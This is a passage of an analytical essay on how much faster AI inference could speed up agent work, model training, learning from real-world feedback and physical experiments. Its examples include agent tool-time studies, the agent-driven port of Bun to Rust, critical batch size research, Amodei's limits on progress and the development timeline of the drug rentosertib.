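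| Study | Tasks | Models | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Software repair | Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7-Flash | 13–24%; 20–35% if start-up is left out |
| Park and colleagues | Software repair, terminal work, web research | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13–48% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis, general assistance, software repair, terminal work | Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma4-31B | 2–29% |
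| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Qwen3.8-27B | 35% |
| Yu and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal work) | Qwen3.8-27B | 40% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | Qwen3.8-27B | 3.6–74% |
| Choi and colleagues | Programming | Gemini 3 Flash | 39% |
| Chang and colleagues | Operating a desktop; running research experiments | Kimi-K2.6; DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Over 70%; 90% |

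Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Zheng and colleagues included the time needed to start the agent and its container, an isolated environment that holds the project's software. Start-up took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time, mostly because the system had to adjust file ownership in containers of up to 17 gigabytes. Keeping a container running between jobs avoids most of this delay. When start-up is excluded, the average share of time spent on tools rises to 20 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 35 per cent for GLM-4.7-Flash.

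The model's speed also affects how the time is divided, because the same tool call takes up a larger share of a shorter job. Yuan and colleagues found one of the highest model shares, 71 to 98 per cent, with models that ran slowly. Each agent received about 30 tokens per second when 15 shared the machine, and about 10 when 25 did. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, tools took at most 17.6 per cent of the time. If the models had run four times faster, the same tool calls would have taken about 46 per cent, close to the 48 per cent that Park and colleagues measured in one harness on that benchmark. The model Park and colleagues used is faster because it uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. But speed probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Yu and colleagues measured a tool share of 40 per cent with a model about as large as those of Yuan and colleagues. Yu and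 colleagues also used a different harness and only 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

The share of an agent's time spent on tools varies most with the task. Yu and colleagues found that, with the same model and harness, tools took 3.6 per cent of the time when the agent wrote a decoder for compressed files and 74 per cent in a task called Parameter golf. Tasks that involve restructuring a program or training a model include dozens of tool calls of 30 seconds or longer. In general assistance, fetching web pages can be slow. Even among the software repairs that Zheng and colleagues timed, tools took between zero and 86 per cent of the time, excluding start-up.

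For these reasons, no single percentage describes how agents spend their time. Chang and colleagues point out that the same application can seem limited by the model if the model is slow, or by its tools if the container is slow. These measurements also describe agents working without interruption, but Chang and colleagues found that sessions in commercial use often sit idle for minutes or hours between steps.

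### What faster inference can gain

By Amdahl's law, these shares limit the overall speedup from faster inference. Suppose tools take 35 per cent of the time, as on SWE-bench Verified, and the model takes the other 65 per cent. If inference becomes 15 times faster, roughly the step from 65 to 1,000 tokens per second, the job takes 0.35 + 0.65/15, or 0.393, of the original time, which makes it about 2.5 times faster. Tools then take 89 per cent of the shortened time, and even infinitely fast inference could make the job at most 2.9 times faster than it was originally.

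| Share of time in tools | Speed-up with 2.5× faster inference | Speed-up with 15× faster inference | Limit for faster inference | Limit for hiding tool time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 2.4 | 10 | 28 | 1.04 |
| 35% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 74% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 3.8 |

The last column shows how much faster a job could run if its tool time were hidden, which Yu and colleagues wanted to do by running tools while the model is still working. They use the expression 1/(1−f), where f is the share of time spent in tools. In the earlier account of Amdahl's law, f was the share spent thinking. A job with 74 per cent tool time could run up to 3.8 times as fast if all the waiting for tools disappeared, but at most 1.35 times as fast with a faster model. Hiding tool time would gain almost nothing for the decoder, which spends only 3.6 per cent of its time in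 tools.

To reach the 3.8-fold speedup, tools would also have to run in parallel. If they ran one at a time, they alone would take 74 per cent of the original time, so the job could run at most 1.35 times faster.

### Parallel and early tool calls

Making several tool calls in the same turn is the simplest way to reduce the waiting, but it saves little in practice because agents rarely do it. In the 212 long runs that Yu and colleagues examined, the agent spent 9,315 seconds in tools on average, and parallel calls saved only 54 seconds. Fewer than one turn in ten contained more than one call. An agent usually needs to see one result before it can decide on its next call.

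But an agent's calls don't always depend on the results of earlier ones. Checking one file, for example, may not need the result of a test on another. Yu and colleagues found that only four calls in one sequence of six had to happen one after another. To run independent calls sooner, a system has to guess what the agent will ask for and start the work before the request arrives. Processor designers use the same technique and call it speculative execution.

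*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) takes the guess from the model itself. Just after the model starts reasoning, the system copies the model's current state and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately. The copy named the right tool 75 to almost 100 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. But on GAIA, a test of general assistance, only 7.6 per cent of guesses made at the start of the reasoning matched the final call exactly, compared with 61 per cent of those made four-fifths of the way through. An early guess saves more time but is more often wrong, so the system waits to run the guessed call until the copy assigns it a high probability. If the final call matches the guess, the result may already be available; otherwise, the system runs the final call as usual.

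On GAIA, this cut the median time per question by 10 per cent, from 34.7 to 31.2 seconds. The gain was larger for the slowest questions, with the 95th percentile falling by 18 per cent. Tools took between 16 and 37 per cent of the time in the group's tests, so even perfect guesses could have made the jobs at most about 1.6 times faster.

Yu and colleagues built a system that tries to predict an agent's calls several turns ahead. One small model predicts the next call and another predicts its result, which the system uses to predict the call after that. Each predicted call runs in a private copy of the files. The agent receives the result only if it makes the same call and nothing the call depended on has changed. The system made agents 1.31 times faster on SWE-bench Verified and 1.35 times faster on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-Marathon the average speedup was 1.27 times, with about 2.1 times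 on Parameter golf and almost none on tasks with few slow calls. The agents solved 41.7 per cent of the SWE-bench problems both with and without the system.

Not every action can run early. The system does not predict edits, since their content depends on what the agent has read, and it cannot take back a message once sent over the network. Wrong predictions also waste computing time. The agent accepted 42 per cent of the predicted calls, and the group estimates that the system would stop being worthwhile if that share fell to about 20 per cent.

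With faster inference, tools take up a larger share of the time, as Bai and colleagues note, so there is more to gain from hiding them. But a system that starts a call during the model's reasoning has less time to hide it in. Suppose the system correctly guesses a call 2,000 tokens before the model writes it. The tool gets a head start of 40 seconds at 50 tokens per second, but only two seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. At the faster speed, a one-minute test would still delay the agent by 58 seconds. Guessing further ahead would help, but none of the chains of guesses that Yu and colleagues studied produced more than four usable results in a row.

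### Faster tools

Tools can also be made faster directly, without guessing. In programming, tests are the obvious target. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues timed, tests took up 73 per cent of the time for shell commands (instructions typed to the operating system) with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 45 per cent with GLM-4.7-Flash. In the example with 35 per cent tool time, making inference 15 times faster would make the whole task 2.5 times faster. Halving the tool time as well would make it 4.6 times faster.

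More processor cores can help if jobs are competing for them. When Choi and colleagues increased the number of cores from two to eight, software repair became 1.88 times faster at the model's normal speed. With the model slowed down threefold, the same increase sped up repair by only 9 per cent. Speeding up the tools helps more when the model is fast, and vice versa.

An agent can skip some tool calls by reusing stored results. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 search queries from a commercial service and found that repeated queries made up two-thirds of the traffic. Their system avoided 35 per cent of the redundant searches this way and reduced total search time by 19 per cent. Stored results are less useful for tests, which an agent usually reruns because it has changed the code.

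### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the work took 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

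The job suited agents because they could check their work automatically. Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks, written in TypeScript rather than Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on both the old and new versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial enabling factor. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, also rejects many memory errors that Zig would have let through.

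Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. He divided the work among 64 agents, with 16 in each of four copies of the project. Two other instances of Claude reviewed each piece of code. At first the agents undid one another's work by running commands that affected the whole project. Sumner banned these commands, along with Rust's build tool and anything else that was slow.

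During the writing stage, the agents hardly waited for tools. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this stage took about two days, and none of the resulting code compiled. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours. Most of the remaining time was spent getting the program to run, passing the tests and cleaning up the code.

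The writing went fast mostly because many agents worked at once. At its peak the group produced about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 per agent. If a line of code has ten tokens, each agent averaged less than four tokens per second. Even if only one agent in four was writing while the others reviewed and corrected, each writer produced about 14 tokens per second, well below a flagship model's ordinary speed. One agent working at the same per-agent pace would have needed about four months to do those two days of work.

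Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days. Many handled successive stages, such as writing the code, fixing compiler errors and passing the tests, and a later stage could not start until the earlier one had produced something to work on, however many agents he used. He also spent most of the period reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions. His comparison with a year of human work therefore reflects the combined effect of many agents, work around the clock, the quality of the model and its speed. Nobody has repeated the port at a different token speed to isolate the effect of speed.

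Faster inference would probably have shortened the two days of writing almost in proportion, because the agents were running no slow tools. But even if the writing had taken no time, the port would still have taken nine days unless the later stages had also gone faster. Those stages included model time, but the agents also had to compile the program and run its tests to find out what was still wrong. Sumner could use 64 agents at once because the old program was already divided into files that they could translate separately. When each design decision depends on the result of the last test, less of the work can be divided among agents, so the speed of a single agent and its tests matters more.

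## Learning: stored data, simulators and the real world

The agents that ported Bun already knew Zig and Rust because their model had learned both languages in training. Faster hardware can also speed up learning. It helps most when a system learns from stored data or practice in a simulator, where the pace depends on the computer, and least when it learns from events in the real world.

### Stored data

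Developers train a language model by making a long series of small corrections, called updates. For each update, the model predicts the next token throughout a batch of example texts. The training program then works out which changes to the weights would have improved the predictions, and makes them. The next update starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the previous one has finished. Therefore

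training time = number of sequential updates × time per update

Faster chips reduce the time each update takes. If a machine does every part of an update ten times faster, including moving data between chips, it finishes the same training on stored data in almost exactly a tenth of the time and produces the same model.

Adding chips works differently. Developers mostly use extra chips to process a larger batch in each update, hoping to need fewer updates. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explained why this works only up to a point. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best correction, so doubling it makes each update much more useful and nearly halves the number required. Two very large batches give almost the same correction, so combining them adds little. The turning point is the critical batch size. If S is the number of updates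 needed to reach a given performance, E the number of examples processed, and S_min and E_min the smallest possible values of each, then

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. Solving the equation for other sizes gives the following values.

| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
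|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size makes training 5.5 times faster, if each update takes as long as before. The next tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much computation.

More recently, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size, the largest that does no harm, in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took copies of OLMo, an open language model, saved at different points in its training, and continued training each with several batch sizes. The critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was much the same in models with one billion and seven billion weights. The group then trained the smaller model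 with a batch that grew from 1,024 to 4,096 documents. This took 43 per cent fewer updates than a constant batch of 1,024 and gave a slightly lower prediction error. A constant batch of 4,096 took 75 per cent fewer updates, but the final error was slightly higher. The general shape of the trade-off has held up better than the 2018 method of predicting the critical size from the noise, which gave values several orders of magnitude too low for these models.

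More data allows larger batches, but not proportionally larger ones. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. A hundred times as much text therefore allows a batch ten times as large, but still requires ten times as many sequential updates. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits a formula in which one part of a model's error shrinks only as the batch grows and another only as the number of updates grows. Extra chips can reduce the first part by allowing larger batches, but reducing the second takes more updates, which requires either more time or faster updates.

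In principle, these sequential steps set a minimum training time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that a three-month training run could not exceed about 10³¹ operations with the technology of the time, because the delays within and between chips would add up to more than three months. Near that limit, shortening the delays would help but adding chips would not. They estimated that training runs would reach the limit in about seven years at the growth rates of the time.

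### When the text runs out

Sequential time becomes a more immediate problem once developers run out of new text and must repeat old text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that repetition favours small batches. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained repeatedly on a billion tokens of text, had a lower error with batches of 64 sequences than with batches of 512. This is probably because the noise in small batches discourages overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

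Training with small batches requires many updates. Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text, which would need about 214 passes through the text and 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds each, the updates would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100 chips. Large AI companies have far more chips, but using them to enlarge the batch would make the model worse. Chips that completed each update ten times faster would cut the time to about 2.3 years. The extrapolation starts from models at least 46 times smaller, so it illustrates the problem rather than forecasting training time.

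Small-scale measurements support this. A large batch on 64 GPUs gave the best model when there was time for only 8,000 updates, but a small batch on 16 GPUs did better when there was time for 32,000. Chips four times faster would fit those 32,000 updates into the time that 8,000 take now. Using more chips of the old speed to enlarge the batch could not provide that gain.

However, faster chips do not increase the amount of text. The 1.5-billion-weight model originally stopped improving after 8 passes through the text. Choosing a better batch size raised this limit to 20, and further changes to the method, such as cutting the text into new sequences on each pass, raised it to 32. With faster hardware, the model would have reached each limit sooner, but the limits would have been the same.

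### Simulators

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. If it acts in a simulator, the computer's speed determines how fast it can practice.

OpenAI's agents for Dota 2, a team strategy game, learned by playing against themselves. According to McCandlish and colleagues, tens of thousands of copies of the game ran at once, and a single update drew on more than a million moments of play. OpenAI reported in 2019 that the agents had played for about 45,000 years in ten months, some 54,000 times faster than one game at normal speed. Most of that speedup came from running many copies at once. The professional players whom the agents beat that year had learned the game in far less playing time, so the agents' sample efficiency (how much a system learns from a given number of observations) was very poor. The simulator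 made up for this by supplying enormous amounts of practice.

Robots can practise in simulation too. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to turn a block to a chosen position with a simulated robotic hand. The program got about 100 years of practice in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times real speed. OpenAI then used it to control a physical hand.

The Dota 2 agents practised in the game itself, so what they learned applied to real matches. A simulated robot hand, however, only approximates a physical one. If the simulated block is a little less slippery than the real one, the program learns a grip that drops the real block, and faster hardware only helps it learn the wrong grip sooner. OpenAI dealt with this by randomly varying friction, weights and other properties during practice, so that the program had to learn to control a range of possible hands. Programs trained without this variation mostly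 failed on the physical hand. Training with it requires more practice, and it works only if the real world falls within the range the designers included.

Training can also begin in simulation and finish on the real robot, as *SLAC* (2025) describes. Real trials are expensive, so the method aims to learn as much as possible from a few of them. The simulator reduces the real practice required, but the rest can go only as fast as the robot moves.

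### Rounds of feedback

Outside a simulator, a learner has to wait for results. The feedback delay is the time between an action and the result from which a system can learn. If each attempt depends on the result of the one before, then

minimum learning time = number of dependent rounds × feedback delay

If each test takes a week and depends on the result of the previous one, 20 tests take 20 weeks, however fast the AI system thinks. Suppose a manufacturer wants the smallest dose of a preservative that keeps a sauce fresh for a week, and can choose among 1,048,576 doses. The manufacturer tests the middle dose and waits a week to see whether the sauce spoils. The result shows which half of the range contains the answer. Each further test halves the range again, and the twentieth leaves a single dose.

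Running 1,000 trials at once speeds up the search only if it reduces the number of rounds. A thousand jars with the same middle dose would make each week's result more reliable, but the search would still take 20 weeks. Jars with different doses, spread evenly across the range, would narrow the range much faster.

| Doses tested at once | Rounds | Weeks | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
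| 3 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
| 1,023 | 2 | 2 | 2,046 |
| 1,048,575 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

As with batch size, the learner can take fewer sequential steps by using more examples, but each further reduction requires more extra examples than the last. The search for a dose suits this approach unusually well because the manufacturer can list every possible test in advance. Someone improving a product in response to complaints can't test the fifth version at the start, since its design depends on what customers dislike about the fourth. Having a thousand customers would give clearer feedback on each version, but might hardly change the number of versions needed.

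### More computation per observation

A learner can also reduce the number of rounds by getting more out of each result. Faster hardware helps by allowing more computation before the next result arrives. In reinforcement learning, an agent can do this by storing its past experience and learning from it repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the replay ratio as the number of updates the agent makes per step it takes in its environment. If a robot acts ten times a second and an update takes 5 milliseconds, there is time for 20 updates per step, or 200 on a machine ten times faster.

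According to *R2R2* (2026), standard methods that learn from stored experience typically make one update per step, because more would cause overfitting, while recent methods often make about 20. Researchers have had to change the methods to reach that number. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) covers one case in which two adjustments that keep the learning stable allowed reliable gains up to five updates per step.

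The gains from training more on stored experience stop because that experience is limited and goes out of date. An agent that trains too heavily on its first few experiences overfits to them, which researchers call primacy bias. Its behaviour also changes as it learns, so old records describe situations it no longer encounters.

How soon the gains stop depends on the task and the method. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) found that an agent playing the Atari game BankHeist, where rewards are rarer than in Breakout, kept improving as the replay ratio rose. In Breakout, its performance peaked at a low ratio and then declined. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that, across five sets of tasks, a method called MR.Q improved consistently with more updates per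 step, while another, Newt, gained less and was more sensitive to the increase.

A better method can improve results more than additional computation. *AltNet* (2025) compared a new method with SAC, a widely used one, after 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps of experience. The new method scored higher each time, even though SAC used higher replay ratios, meaning more training updates per step of experience. In *SLAC*'s robot experiments, several established remedies for overfitting didn't help, but cutting the batch from 256 stored steps to 64 improved performance considerably.

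*Skip What You Can Predict* (2026) measured how much time such methods save in training a language model. In this kind of training, the model writes a batch of answers, receives scores for them and updates its weights. The new method does more computation on each batch, so that one update changes the model about as much as several ordinary ones. Across three models, it reached a standard method's best score with 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer batches. Each batch took about 1.5 times as long, so calendar time fell by a smaller factor, 2.1 to 3.4.

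When feedback takes a long time to arrive, the extra computation would add almost no calendar time, because the machine could do it while waiting for the next result. If a similar method worked for a task with 20 weekly rounds, it would cut the wait from 20 weeks to between four and seven. Once more computation per result stopped helping, a faster machine would sit idle for the rest of each week.

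### Hawkins's argument

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that a machine might think a million times faster than a person without learning a million times faster, because new knowledge of the world comes from interacting with it.

Hawkins's reasons come from his theory of the brain, which he explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*. He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, an internal representation of what things are like, where they are and how they behave. People build this model by moving around and handling things. To learn the layout of an unfamiliar house, for example, a person has to walk from room to room and open the doors. A mind running a million times faster would learn no more about the house from the same walk than a careful human visitor could.

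Prediction matters to the argument because a learner corrects its model when a prediction fails. Hawkins gives the example of a bottle cap that turns the opposite way from what he expects, which shows him that his model of the bottle was wrong. Someone who only thinks about the bottle can work out what the model implies, but has to turn the cap to discover the error.

The argument is strongest for facts that nobody has recorded. Hawkins grants that people also learn from books, and a language model can take in a written record much faster than any person. If plans of the house exist, a machine can learn its layout from them in a moment. Ten robots could explore ten rooms at the same time and pool what they find, so his example applies more to a single body than to a machine with many. Physical exploration still limits how fast a machine can learn when no record exists and each observation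 depends on the last, as when the key to each locked door is behind the one before it.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies similar reasoning to the AI industry and expects progress outside programming to wait for results from real use. He is arguing against the view that AI systems will soon automate AI research and then quickly become superhuman at everything without leaving the data centre. His argument is about better and more numerous AI systems, but it would apply equally to faster ones.

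The argument starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they have practised. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models and describes an engineer spending a week on each task to correct a single observed weakness. For most work, practice material doesn't exist. The internet has plenty of advice on negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, because published code is the work itself.

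Better sample efficiency would not solve this problem, in his view, because a system needs some examples to learn from, however much it learns from each one. He gives two reasons why simulation would not solve it either. First, a system that has never done a job can't tell whether a simulation of that job rewards the right things. Even in programming, Reed notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept in a well-known test. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so an isolated system would get better at its own tests while its real ability fell behind. Second, some information does not exist until people act. For example, nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new product, because many of them have not yet formed a preference.

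Reed warns that he makes bold claims, and says his view of the companies' data is partly a guess. He also sees some ways around the problem. AI companies are their own customers for code and for some legal and marketing work, so they can gather real feedback in-house. They could also build factories and record the workers, though he expects that to be slow and expensive.

Reed himself raises the best objection, which is that people do well in unfamiliar jobs because they learn as they go, and an AI system that could do the same would not need the data in advance. It could be deployed knowing little about a job and master it within days. Reed replies that researchers could not develop such a system in isolation, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good way of learning from a bad one. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because researchers can withhold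 a programming language, a game or a branch of mathematics from a model's training and then measure how fast the model learns it. It is an open question whether a system that learns games quickly would also learn to negotiate quickly, but Reed doesn't show that it wouldn't.

If the objection is right, the system needs fewer rounds of real feedback, but each round still lasts until the real-world result is known. An agent that answers customers' questions may find out within ten minutes whether an answer helped, so even 1,000 rounds, each depending on the last, would take only about a week. Copies working for other companies could shorten that by sharing what they learn. An agent that raises money for new companies might wait three months to learn whether a pitch succeeded, so ten such rounds would take two and a half years.

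## Physical work and experiments

In a laboratory or on a building site, the action itself is slow. A person or a machine has to grow the cells, mix the chemicals or pour the concrete before there is any result to wait for. By contrast, an agent that raises money may wait three months for an answer, but sending the request takes almost no time. Faster hardware can shorten the planning before physical work and the analysis afterwards, but the pace of the work itself depends on materials, machines, budgets and habits, some of which are much easier to change than others.

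### Delays from nature and delays from practice

Living things grow at their own rate. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in the best conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. A study that follows human cells through ten divisions therefore takes about ten days. Concrete hardens through a slow chemical reaction with water, and engineers usually judge its strength after 28 days. Builders also can't put up walls until the foundation can bear them.

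Machines that move things run into mechanics. Suppose a robot arm can accelerate at a rate a and has to carry a tray over a distance d. It speeds up for the first half of the way and brakes for the second, so

time per move = 2 × √(d/a)

Moving an object the same distance in half the time takes four times the acceleration, and so four times the force. Moving it ten times faster takes a hundred times the force, and an open tray of liquid would spill long before that.

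Other delays come from equipment, money or custom. Cloning a piece of DNA, which McCarty describes as a step in nearly all molecular biology, takes up to a week because each of its several stages lasts between a few hours and a day. Some of those stages turned out to be unnecessary, and Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes newer methods that join the DNA fragments in one step instead of several. Price also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run at once. Making one letter of DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and costs about $0.10 now, but according to McCarty the price has not fallen since 2020.

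The two kinds of delay differ in whether they would remain if a laboratory had unlimited money, staff and equipment. Researchers can sometimes shorten even the delays that would remain by choosing a faster natural process. For example, the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, so using it in place of *E. coli* would halve the wait for growth.

Laboratory evolution is a much larger example. Biologists breed a molecule for some purpose by making many variants, keeping the best and repeating. In Harvard Magazine's *Harnessing Evolution* (2016), the chemist David Liu explains that a round used to take about a week, so a thousand rounds would have taken two decades. In 2011 his laboratory developed a method called PACE, which uses a virus that reproduces extremely quickly. With PACE, a thousand rounds take six weeks, or about an hour each. The old pace depended on the method,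 although it had looked like a fact of nature. PACE rounds still take time, and the method works only where experimenters can link the property they want to the virus's ability to reproduce.

### Amodei's five limits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives the best-known list of what would hold back a very capable AI. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots help little. He asks which other things become scarce once intelligence is plentiful, and names five.

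The first limit on his list is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might not help much until someone builds a bigger accelerator. The third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. The fourth is constraints from humans, which include laws, ethical limits and people's reluctance to change their habits. The last is physical law, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit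 of information.

Amodei applies the list to an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs in millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that it could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. This tenfold acceleration is no greater than the lowest speed he assumes for a single copy, even though he also assumes greater intelligence and millions of copies.

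Amodei expects that AI could speed up biology by as much as tenfold, mostly because of how much progress depends on new ideas. He estimates that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that AI systems could pursue many discoveries at once, since most don't depend on one another.

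He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration. A decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments, with many running in parallel, whereas a single year would require nearly everything to work the first time. In computing terms, he expects AI to raise biology's throughput far more than it lowers its latency.

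One objection is that Amodei never shows why AI could not reduce or get around most of these limits. The AI systems he describes could put more thought into each delay than humanity has so far put into any subject. Capable robots alone might run experiments ten times faster than people do. AI may also far surpass the best people. Amodei expects it to keep getting smarter quickly, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what this achieves, which is the claim the objection disputes.

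The reply is right that the essay contains no proof, and with PACE, researchers did think of a way around a delay that had seemed natural. But Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around most of the limits over time, for instance by inventing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits. So the two sides disagree mainly about how soon these workarounds will arrive, and listing many possible shortcuts doesn't show when any of them will be ready. Researchers would have to develop and test each new method using the old ones, so the first improvements would come at something like the old pace.

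In an essay responding to Amodei's, McCarty shares the hope but thinks that faster experiments and better measurements will have to come first, because they would supply the data to build more powerful AI models of the cell. For example, nobody can reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene without trying it.

### One medicine from target to approval

These delays add up in drug development. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. It is the first such drug to reach Phase III, the large trial that normally precedes approval.

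In the earlier Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. With so few patients, divided among several doses, much of the result could be due to chance. The Phase III trial is expected to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026).

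The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The doctor leading the trial says approval will take three to four years from the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Approval is therefore unlikely before late 2029, and the drug may still fail.

The molecule existed by February 2023, when the US drug regulator gave it a special status for treatments of rare diseases. Suppose finding the target and designing the molecule had taken two years before that.

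| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the molecule | 24 (assumed) |
| From the US rare-disease status to the plan for Phase III (February 2023 to June 2025) | 28 |
| From the plan to the first Phase III patient (June 2025 to September 2026) | 15 |
| From the first Phase III patient to approval | 36–48 (estimated) |
| Total | 103–115 |

If the design had taken no time, patients would get the drug two years sooner, after 79 to 91 months instead of 103 to 115, an overall speed-up of about 1.3 times. If the design stage had originally taken four years, eliminating it would give a speed-up of 1.5 to 1.6 times. The true gain is probably smaller, because the table leaves out any testing between the finished design and February 2023, and because designing a drug includes making and testing molecules in the laboratory, which fast chips don't speed up.

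Biology accounts for a small part of the remaining time. The two trials treat each patient for 12 weeks and 52 weeks, about 15 months in total. The other 64 to 76 months go to things like finding patients, preparing trials, analysing results and waiting for regulators. Some of this work protects patients and can't simply be dropped. But much of the delay depends on how people organise trials, and they can sometimes decide to skip a whole stage. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company chose to skip Phase IIb, a further mid-sized trial, in China. As a result, the company enters its largest trial with less evidence that the drug works.

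The length of the treatment period is also partly a choice. The main measure in Phase III is how quickly lung capacity declines over a year, but a drug with a very large effect might show a clear benefit sooner. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect any benefit. COVID vaccines worked well, and regulators approved them in nine months. Amodei thinks two months should have been enough. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took four years, according to Asimov Press.

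Amodei's forecast relies on this kind of improvement. He assumes a drug takes about a year to develop, which would allow five to ten generations in 5 to 10 years, each building on the last. At rentosertib's pace, ten years would be enough for only one. Faster thinking would not shorten development that much unless it also led to drugs with larger effects or better ways of testing them. Treatments against ageing could take even longer to evaluate. Amodei notes that even if medicine doubled the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet.

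### Laboratories that run themselves

Automation can reduce the delays caused by manual work and limited working hours. A self-driving laboratory combines robots with a program that chooses the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which the program uses its current model to select an experiment and translates it into instructions, the robots carry them out, and the program analyses the results and updates its model before choosing again.

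A self-driving laboratory can save time by running each experiment faster or by needing fewer experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure the second effect. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy, such as choosing at random, needs to reach a goal, divided by the number the laboratory's program needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments and the program takes 10, the factor is 6. The enhancement factor compares their best results after the same number of experiments.

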